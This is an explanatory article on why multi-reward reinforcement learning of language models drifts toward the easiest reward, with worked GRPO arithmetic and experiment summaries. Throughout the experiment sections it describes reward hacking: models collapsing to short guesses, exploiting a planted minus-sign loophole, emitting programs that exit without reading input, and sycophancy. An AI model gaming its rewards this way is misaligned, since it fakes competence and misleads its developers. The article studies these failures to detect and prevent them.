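# Why reinforcement learning with several rewards favours the one that is easiest to game, and how to detect it before release

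## What does it mean to train a model on several rewards at once?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it near the end of production, once a model can already write fluently, to make its answers more accurate, safer, shorter or better liked. No single score covers all of these qualities, so a training run usually collects several and combines them into one number with a formula. Training raises that number but may not raise the quality the developer cares about most, and a model with this problem can reach the public. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 because the update had made the model noticeably too eager to please.

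### From text predictor to assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The resulting model continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a pre-trained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governorship of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two plain sentences.

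The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts the next token but trains on questions paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model no longer has an example answer to copy. It usually gets only one score for the whole response, with no explanation of which part earned it.

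Training recipes differ widely. For Tülu 3, Lambert reports roughly a million fine-tuning examples, a million pairs of responses marked with a preference, and then a small run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. By 2026, several developers were training specialist models separately and then merging their skills into one model (nine specialists for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4). This divides the tasks among models, but a single response can still receive several scores.

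Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. All reinforcement learning does to the model is change those probabilities.

### Where the scores come from

Each separate score is a *reward channel*. The most reliable channels are programs that check the model's output, for example by comparing the last line of a mathematical solution with the known answer or running code against a set of tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used both checks to train the model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), along with a rule that checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Such checks are narrow, and a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

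Most of what people want from an assistant can't be checked against an answer key, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on pairs of responses in which a judge has picked the better one. It learns to give the preferred response the higher score, which means its score predicts the judge's approval. The judge can be a human or a language model. DeepSeek had another of its language models compare each of 66,000 pairs four times, with the two responses in random order, and trained its helpfulness reward model on the results. It trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

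A language model can also grade responses directly, often with a rubric, which is a checklist written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The model has to grade whether the response names exactly five artifacts, which anyone can verify, but also whether its language "stimulates curiosity", which is a matter of taste.

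The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of reward, which are programs, reward models and model judges. Products with many users add a fourth, user reactions such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI says its reward signals have to take into account whether users like the answers, along with correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its published rules for model behaviour.

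The *primary reward* is the channel that measures the main task. An *auxiliary reward* encourages some further property, such as brevity, tidy formatting or consistent use of one language.

### One prompt through one training step

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking a model for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. The correct answer is 4. Their primary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for a response shorter than 200 tokens and 0 otherwise.

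Training begins with the policy generating a group of responses to the prompt, called *rollouts*. Suppose it generates four. Response A works through the problem correctly in 205 tokens. Response B is a wrong eight-token guess with no reasoning. Response C is long and wrong, and response D reaches the right answer in a few lines.

Each response now has two scores, and the update needs one. The formula that turns many into one is the *aggregation rule*. Yang and colleagues find that current practice typically resorts to a weighted sum with fixed weights:

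R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the scores on the k channels, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights the developer has chosen. For the first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek added the accuracy and format scores with equal weight.

The total R still does not say how strongly to reinforce a response, because a total of 1 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind DeepSeek's model and many since, settles this by comparing each response with its siblings. It computes an *advantage*:

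Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group)

With equal weights the four totals are 1, 1, 0 and 2. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is about 0.71.

| Response | Correct | Short | Total, equal weights | Advantage | Total, brevity at half weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.45 |
| B: short guess, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
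| C: long, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |
| D: short, right | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 | 1.5 | +1.34 |

The update then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. D becomes more probable and C less probable. Under equal weights, the probabilities of A and B stay the same, although one solves the problem and the other does not. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that once a rule has added up the channels, the update has no information about which of them a response satisfied. Halving the weight on brevity separates A from B in this group, but the method does not supply the right weight.

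Because the advantage is relative, a group in which every response has the same total yields advantages of zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. (*OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and notes that results depend on the convention used for the standard deviation.) Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If four responses have totals of 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, the last has an advantage of +1.73, more than D received above for being the only response to satisfy both channels. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which would give D an advantage of 1 and the response with the extra tenth of a point only 0.075.

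### Climbing, and a brake on the climb

One such step changes the model very little. The run that produced DeepSeek's first reasoning model had 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. Engineers call this kind of process *hill-climbing*. It repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that raises the score. The score is only the combined reward, so a quality that no channel measures has no effect on the direction. A channel that rises sharply with a small change to the model has a strong effect on the direction, however unimportant that channel is.

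Developers usually restrain the climb. GRPO limits how far a single batch of responses can push any probability, and it subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over responses y of P(y) × log(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

P(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and Q(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows fastest when the trained model often produces responses that the reference model almost never would.

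Suppose the reference model answers with a bare guess 10% of the time and the trained model does so 60% of the time. Counting only "guess" and "no guess", the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.75. Counting every distinct response separately could make it larger, never smaller. Training multiplies the divergence by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the objective. DeepSeek set β at 0.001, which would make the penalty for this large change less than a thousandth of a point, compared with one point for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to a recent version of itself rather than to its starting point.

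### When the score and the goal part company

The *true reward* is what the developer wants. Training has no access to it, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the true reward. With several channels, the proxy is the combined number R.

The general worry predates language models and is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's original wording was about statistical regularities, which tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. When Goodhart's law applies, the model does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy doesn't quite match the goal.

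DeepSeek, for example, reported that while it trained a model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising as performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because it had found that training on them for longer could cause this problem.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the phenomenon its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J*(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards form a *hackable* pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

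J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders, so training that moves from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but makes the model worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0) but has lower true value (1 against 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless, but in this example omitting a second room makes it hackable.

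Whether two rewards can be unhackable depends on the range of policies. Skalse and colleagues (2022) prove that when a policy may mix its actions in any proportions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives all policies the same value. An average reward is linear in the probabilities, so unless one of these conditions holds, some small shift of probability raises one average and lowers the other. In the arithmetic example, moving probability from A to B makes answers shorter but less often correct. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. A language model seems closer to the first case because its probabilities can move by tiny amounts. But the theorem shows only that a reversal exists, not that training will find it, and the 2022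 paper describes its own definitions as conservative.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the starting policy's. Suppose a model's true quality rises from 50 to 60 and then falls to 55, while the proxy rises throughout. The fall from 60 to 55 is a reversal in the 2022 sense, but it isn't hacking under the 2024 definition because 55 is still above the starting 50. The 2022 definition is more useful to a developer choosing between two checkpoints of the same run, since it counts the five-point drop.

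A loss on one reward channel is sometimes a deliberate trade-off. When DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping its reasoning in one language, coding scores dipped slightly. The company accepted this because people found the output easier to read, which was one of its goals.

A reward that is easy to earn is different from one that is easy to game. A reward is *easy to earn* if the policy can obtain it reliably with little skill. For example, almost any model can earn a reward for brevity by stopping before 200 tokens, and the response really is short. A reward is *easy to game* if the score can go up without an improvement in the quality it stands for, as when a reward model gives higher scores for a confident tone. Better grading helps with gaming but not with a reward that is merely easy to earn, because those scores are already accurate.

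The distinction is fairly clear with one reward but less so with several. Yuan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe failures in which every reward measured something real. The policy trains on the total reward, and under equal weights the eight-token wrong guess earned the same total as the full solution.

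## Why does training favour the reward that is cheapest to obtain?

A short guess and a full solution can earn the same total reward. But a model can keep its answer under 200 tokens on every attempt, while it solves a hard problem only some of the time. Guessing therefore earns more over many attempts, even though the sum weights correctness and brevity equally.

In that case the formula gives its highest average score to the wrong behaviour. Training can also fail even when the formula scores the ideal response highest, because the policy stops producing the samples it would need to learn from. Sometimes a reward channel is faulty and gives credit for something other than the quality it is meant to measure. These causes can occur together, but they need different repairs, since improving the formula does not fix a faulty channel.

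### When the sum ranks guessing first

Li and colleagues analyse a very small version of the problem, with one prompt and a policy that chooses among three actions, each standing for a kind of response. One action never earns any reward. The easy action, such as a short guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and occasionally the primary reward too. The task-focused action, such as working out the answer, is meant to earn the primary reward.

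Two numbers describe the situation. The *compatibility*, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and the model gives both actions the same chance. The *primary success rate*, ρ, is the chance that the task-focused action earns the primary reward in the cases where it doesn't earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 the outcomes have these probabilities:

| Action | Both rewards | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither | Average sum | Average true reward |
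|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Task-focused | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The sum adds the two rewards with equal weight. The last column assumes a developer who really values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. The task-focused action is right 91% of the time and the easy action 10% of the time, yet the easy action has the higher sum. The whole difference of 0.09 comes from the 9% of attempts in which the task-focused action earns nothing at all. In general,

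average for easy − average for task-focused = (1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (score for one reward − score for none)

which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. If the model became so good at the task that ρ reached 0.99, the difference would shrink to 0.009, but the easy action would still be ahead.

Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this result from averages to training. It applies to any *symmetric* aggregation rule, one whose result stays the same when the two channels are swapped. The rule must also never lower the score for an extra success, and must score one success higher than none. GRPO then moves the probability of the easy action towards 1 from any starting policy, for any η and ρ below 1.

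The proof compares the two actions using the same random draws. If both responses earn both rewards, their scores are equal. If neither earns both, the easy action still earns the auxiliary reward, while the task-focused action earns the equally valuable primary reward with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. The easy action therefore never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. In GRPO, raising a response's total reward never lowers its advantage if the other responses in the group stay the same, so the easy action has the higher average advantage at every point in training. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, the worthless action has a negative average advantage and disappears. Once only two actions remain, any gain for the easy action is an equal loss for the task-focused action.

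The true reward can rise early in such a run. The expected push on an action is its average advantage multiplied by its current probability, so an action the policy already uses often can gain probability faster for a while. Li and colleagues computed the path of a policy that starts with 45% probability on the task-focused action, 5% on the easy one and 50% on the worthless one. The task-focused action gained probability at first, and the true reward rose. The easy action then overtook it and had 99% of the probability after 10,235 updates.

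Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the developer wants. If the true reward is w_P for correctness plus w_A for brevity, the task-focused action is truly better when

ρ × w_P > w_A

With ρ = 0.9 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.1, so the drift towards guessing is hacking. If ρ is only 0.3 and the developer's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0.3, so a quick guess is the better response by that developer's own standard. A long attempt would probably fail anyway, and it would take longer to read. Guessing can therefore be a hack on problems the model can solve but a legitimate trade-off on problems it can't. If the developer cares only about correctness, guessing is a hack whenever ρ is above zero.

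The theorem describes a much simpler system than a language model. It assumes two channels that each score 0 or 1, and it replaces each random update with its average. It also leaves out the KL penalty and keeps ρ fixed, although a real model gets better at the task as it trains. The proof extends to Dr. GRPO, but not to a method that normalises each channel separately before adding them. In Li and colleagues' calculations for ρ = 0.9, with the same start as before, that method kept the task-focused action once η reached 0.2.

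The theorem also doesn't establish how long the easy action needs to take over. With ρ = 0.5, η = 0.8 and an initial probability of 1% on the easy action, it needs about a million updates. When two rewards mostly agree, a real run might well end before the easy action takes over.

### Why a small weight may not help

A developer who cares more about correctness can give brevity a smaller weight. Suppose no response can earn both rewards and the training method omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Training then favours the task-focused action if the brevity weight divided by the correctness weight is below ρ, the fraction of serious attempts that succeed. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the ratio is 0.11, so training would favour the task-focused action on any prompt where more than 11% of serious attempts succeed.

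The division can cancel the weight. Suppose a group of eight responses contains no correct answer and three short ones. With a weight of w on brevity, three totals are w and five are zero. The mean is 3w ÷ 8 and the standard deviation is w√15 ÷ 8, so the advantage of a short response is

(w − 3w/8) ÷ (w√15/8) = 5 ÷ √15 ≈ 1.29

The weight w cancels out of the advantage, so a developer who sets it at 0.5 reinforces the three short wrong answers exactly as strongly as one who sets it at 0.01. If K of the n responses in a group earn the only reward on offer, each of those K has an advantage of √((n − K) ÷ K).

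The higher weight on correctness takes effect when a group contains a correct response for comparison. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, a group with the same three short answers, one long correct solution and four long failures gives the solution an advantage of about +2.61 and the short answers about −0.17. On hard problems, many groups contain no correct response. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight have none. At 20% the figure is about one in six, and at 50% it is one in 256.

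Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be when no response can earn both rewards. The table gives the largest safe ratio of auxiliary to primary weight.

| ρ | Without the division | GRPO, starting from a policy that mostly attempts the task | GRPO, starting from a policy that mostly guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
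| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

The division helps on easy prompts. From about ρ = 0.75 upwards, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, because a short wrong answer among seven correct ones has an advantage of −2.65 however small the difference in total reward. On hard prompts, there is no longer a safe range. At ρ = 0.3, a policy that already guessed most of the time ended up guessing every time, even with a ratio of 0.001. At ρ = 0.2 or below, the same happened to a policy that initially attempted the task 85% of the time.

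These figures come from calculations on the small model, and they improve if some responses can earn both rewards. With η = 0.1 and serious attempts far outnumbering guesses at the start, a primary weight about four times the auxiliary weight was enough even at ρ = 0.3. A small auxiliary weight can therefore help, but no single value is safe for every prompt, and a training set mixes prompts of very different difficulty. The calculations also treat each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit of guessing learned on hopeless problems could spread to problems it would otherwise have solved. In Li and colleagues' training runs, lowering the weight prevented the collapse in some settings and only delayed it in others.

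### When training stops producing the best response

The three-action model has no action that reliably earns both rewards, but a real policy may have one. The short correct solution to the remainder problem earned a total of 2, more than any guess. If the policy could produce such a response every time, the sum would rank it first, and the formula would be right about the best policy. Yuan and colleagues describe how training can still fail to reach that policy.

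Their main example is mathematical reasoning with three rewards, for accuracy, format and length. With scores listed in that order, [1,1,1] is a correct, well-formatted, short response, which earns the maximum total of 3 when the rewards have equal weights. Both [1,1,0] and [0,1,1] total 2, although the first is a correct solution that is too long and the second is a short, well-formatted wrong answer. To reach [1,1,1], the long solution needs only trimming, while the wrong answer needs a whole solution. Yet a group made up of these two kinds of response gives the model nothing to learn from, because their totals are equal.

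Yuan and colleagues call this merging *profile aliasing*. It leads to what they call *shortcut lock-in*, because the model learns tidiness and brevity more easily than mathematics and improves at them first.

Suppose that early in training a group of eight responses contains two correct solutions that are long and badly formatted, one short, tidy wrong answer, and five responses that earn no reward. The totals are 1, 1, 2 and five zeros. Each correct solution has an advantage of +0.71, so training reinforces it, but the wrong answer is reinforced more strongly, with an advantage of +2.12. After many such updates, a typical group might contain seven short, tidy wrong answers and one correct solution that is still long and badly formatted. The correct solution's total is still 1, but the group average has risen to 1.875, so its advantage is now −2.65 and training suppresses the same kind of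 response it used to reinforce.

A [1,1,1] response would still have a large positive advantage in that group. But if the policy produces one in every thousand responses, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains one. Most of the other groups consist entirely of [0,1,1] responses, whose equal totals give advantages of zero. The policy is not learning to solve the problem, and hardly anything in the groups pushes it away from the shortcut. In the run that Yuan and colleagues examined, the shortcut took over within about five training steps.

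Yuan and colleagues call the result a local optimum, a point from which every small step lowers the combined reward. That may be too strong, at least for a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately. Li and colleagues cite a proof that such a policy eventually settles on the response with the highest average reward, provided it follows the exact average update and starts by giving every response some probability. If so, the policy can always escape, but escaping can take impractically long. The push on a response is proportional to its probability, so a response that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many updates to recover. Even a run the size of DeepSeek's, which drew about 5.3 million responses, would sample a one-in-a-million response only about five times. Yuan and colleagues support their account with training measurements, not a theorem, and those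 measurements can't show whether the policy is at a true local optimum or escaping very slowly.

Unlike in Theorem 1, the starting point matters here. A policy that already produces the right response fairly often may never adopt the shortcut if that response has the highest summed reward. When guessing has the highest sum, a better initial policy only delays the outcome.

### When the score itself is wrong

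Everything so far works with accurate scores. Many channels also make mistakes, and training is good at turning those up.

Li and colleagues built one such mistake into an experiment by adding a channel that gave credit for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of their problems have a negative answer, so on nearly all the others the credit is an error, and the model can get it by writing a minus sign. In the small model's terms, η is close to zero and the easy action succeeds every time. A loophole is in this sense an extreme case of a reward that is easy to obtain, and the same arithmetic applies.

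Errors are easy to find because a response that exploits one doesn't need the skill the channel was meant to test. Hard prompts make this worse. If seven responses in a group of eight fail and a faulty grader passes the eighth by mistake, that response has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. As before, this value doesn't depend on the channel's weight. On an easier problem, where several honest solutions also pass, the same mistake would produce a much smaller advantage.

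The errors in learned reward models are subtler. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) traces sycophancy to the people who supply the preferences. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, a reward model trained on their choices gives more weight to user satisfaction than the developer would. Similarly, if raters prefer longer answers, the reward model gives more weight to length than the developer would.

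In their theory a model divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities. Each quality has an effective weight:

- if a channel measures it: λ × (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (developer's true weight)
- if no channel measures it: (1 − λ) × (developer's true weight)

λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than the developer's aims, determines what the model does. Suppose the developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, and immediate approval and later usefulness 0.25 each. The reward gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and approval 0.6, and doesn't measure later usefulness. With λ = 0.8, the effective weights are 0.42, 0.53 and 0.05. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the developer would want two-thirds of the effort to go to accuracy and one-sixth to each of the others. The model devotes 38% of its effort to accuracy, 61% to approval and about 0.5%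 to later usefulness.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium that no patch can remove. But they prove only that the division of effort falls short of the ideal whenever the evaluation leaves something out, and the shortfall could be small. The idea of a budget also fits careful checking better than it fits flattery. Careful checking uses tokens that the model could use for something else, while flattery takes almost no effort. Flattery harms accuracy mainly when the pleasing answer differs from the true one, which is a conflict over content more than effort.

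Changing the aggregation rule doesn't help with any of this. Yuan and colleagues propose adjusting the weights during training, but they point out that this does not validate the rewards themselves, so a bias in a reward model can still be passed on to the trained model.

### Older results on measuring part of the job

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of what the test covered.

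In the model, teachers divide their effort between tested and untested skills. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus on tested skills is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested skills. The fraction is the amount of untested teaching that each extra unit of tested teaching displaces, and it comes from the teacher's costs of effort. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and the fraction is 0.8, the best bonus is −0.2, so the school would do better with no bonus than with a positive one. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, the fraction is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁. In Li and colleagues' model, compatibility similarly narrows the gap between the two actions, but it can't reverse it.

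Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition deals with a job that has one part nobody can measure. If the work is worthless without that part, and the worker can move effort freely between the parts, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because any bonus on the measurable part would draw all the effort there. The argument depends on workers doing a reasonable amount without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. The equivalent in training would be to leave a property such as brevity out of the reward and rely on the model's existing behaviour.

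They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils test answers to improve her performance rating. Drilling pupils for a test teaches them what is on it, so their higher scores are accurate, if narrow, whereas leaked answers make the scores false. Drilling is like a model earning a brevity reward by being brief while neglecting the problem, and leaking answers is like a model adding a minus sign.

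*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system optimises only some of the goals its designers care about. In its example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, but because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. The designers measure only revenue and engagement. If the other two can't fall below zero, the system maximises the measured total by raising revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each, which leaves diversity and well-being at zero. The true total is then about 14.1.

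Their first theorem shows that this is general. If the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as any of it remains, the system can give up a little to gain more of an attribute the proxy includes. Optimisation may still raise the true value at first, when the included attributes start low. In the recommender example, the true value rises, levels off and then falls.

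The second theorem shows that the damage has no limit when, roughly, an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains in the measured attributes can't keep making up for the growing loss. Many qualities of a language model have a natural floor. For example, the share of correct answers can't drop below zero. The loss in these qualities is bounded, as it is in the recommender example, where it is about 5.9 points out of 20.

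## What do controlled experiments show, and which ways of combining rewards hold up?

Even when there is a limit to how much problem-solving ability a model can lose, it can still lose nearly all of it. When Li and colleagues trained real language models on pairs of rewards, the share of problems the models could solve fell to a few per cent in some runs, and to zero in one.

### Short guesses, minus signs and programs that quit

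Most of these runs used two open models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. All runs with one model had the same starting point, the same training problems and the same 500 steps, and differed only in how they used the rewards. The primary reward was correctness, which a program checked. Each run then added one auxiliary reward:

- brevity, for a mathematical response shorter than 200 tokens
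- a negative final answer in mathematics
- speed, for a program that needed less than 60 milliseconds of processor time
- immediate exit, for a program that stopped within 3 milliseconds

A developer might want brevity or speed, and some correct responses are short or fast. The other two, the minus-sign loophole and its counterpart in programming, are faults that the researchers planted. In the programming case, no correct program finished within 3 milliseconds.

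The main measure was pass@4, the share of unseen problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct. After training on correctness alone, Qwen3-4B reached 0.634. When the correctness and brevity rewards were simply added together, it reached 0.220, and its average response shrank from 310 tokens to 9, enough for only an answer. With the minus-sign reward, pass@4 fell to 0.041, and practically every answer was negative. In programming, pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with the speed reward added, and 0.108 with the immediate-exit reward added. The smaller model solved none of the test problems after training with the immediate-exit reward. In the example Li and colleagues print, its program outputs a constant without reading the input.

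The nine-token answers were guesses, and the model kept making the same ones. It was right 20.7% of the time with one attempt and only 22.0% with four. After training on correctness alone, the figures were 50.3% and 63.4%.

Guessing still beat the untrained model, whose pass@4 was 0.076. The runs cut off every response at 512 tokens, and the untrained model's responses averaged 497, so most of them probably never reached an answer. Much of the gain from training on correctness may have come from learning to finish in time. Both runs had the same chance to learn this, so the damage done by the brevity reward is the gap between 0.220 and 0.634.

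The guessing model is better for a developer who counts only answers that are both correct and under 200 tokens. That model, trained on the plain sum of the rewards, gave such answers 20.7% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the model trained on correctness alone.

The minus-sign reward had similar effects on larger models and another model family. For two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, pass@4 fell from above 0.92 to about 0.08. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the largest in the study, roughly matched the accuracy of the correctness-only run for most of its training, so stopping early would have hidden the failure. Its accuracy on single attempts then fell to 4.4%, against 70.8% for correctness alone.

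The brevity reward gave less uniform results. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the median response shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early on, grew again, and then fluctuated until the end of the run, when accuracy was 57.9%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reason within its 128-token limit and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%, compared with 76.6% when correctness was the only reward.

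That last result may have been luck, and one good run is weak evidence that a reward rule is safe. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic rule that gives exactly the same advantages as the plain sum when every reward is 0 or 1. Using it amounts to a second run of the same training, and in that run this Llama model ended up giving bare guesses.

Accuracy can also hide the problem. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on problems that were mostly too hard for it, it reached 20.1% accuracy with the correctness reward alone and 17.2% with the plain sum of rewards. The gap is only about three points, but the median response with the plain sum was eight tokens long.

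### The same failure with ordinary rewards

Yuan and colleagues used rewards closer to everyday practice. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with separate scores for accuracy, format and length and a limit of 3,000 tokens per response. With equal weights, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the format and length scores together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

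They then tested the finished models on three sets of competition-style problems. The last row of the table gives the results for their proposed remedy, AMRP (Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection), which changes the weights during training. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Plain sum | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
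| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training on the plain sum made the model much worse at mathematics. On AIME, the hardest of the three sets, its accuracy fell from 26.0 before training to 6.8 after. Yet this model scores well above the one that solves the most problems on the three-way average. A developer who picked a model by that average would repeat the mistake made in training, because the average uses the same formula as the training reward.

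The plain sum did not always do this. With a weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, it raised average accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9. It also did less harm under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older training method that compares each response's reward with a second model's prediction rather than with the rewards of a group of responses. Accuracy ended at 54.3, just below the untrained model's. But the format score reached only 53.5, so PPO may simply have changed the model less overall.

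### Smaller weights and a stronger brake

Li and colleagues compared several remedies on the two Qwen3 models. The table gives pass@4 in mathematics. They estimate the noise in their test scores at about 0.02.

| Rule | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
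| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Constraint | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Gated credit (TAG) | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

Cutting the auxiliary weight to 0.1 prevented the failure in one case out of four. At that weight, the larger model did not exploit the minus-sign loophole, but the smaller one did. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and all of them led to nearly 100% negative answers, though the smaller weights took longer. A developer who tuned the weight on one model could not safely assume it would work on another.

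*Rubric Dropout* ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups, and its results followed the same pattern as those with the small weight. In Yuan and colleagues' setting, giving accuracy twice the weight of each of the other rewards raised accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9, but the model was still ten points below its accuracy before training.

A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, didn't help either. The models still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01, and they hardly learned anything with a coefficient of 1. At the higher setting, the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose only from 4.9% to 5.4% in the brevity run. A value in between may work, but the experiments didn't test one.

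### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO, a multi-objective variant of GRPO, compares the responses in a group on each reward first and only then adds the results:

Aᵢ = sum over channels k of (rᵢₖ − group mean of channel k) ÷ (group standard deviation of channel k)

MO-GRPO keeps some of the information that is lost when rewards are simply added. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one long correct solution, three short wrong answers and four responses that earn nothing. Under the plain sum, the solution and the short answers all have an advantage of +1. Under MO-GRPO, the solution has +1.87 and each short answer has +0.91, because fewer responses in the group were correct than short.

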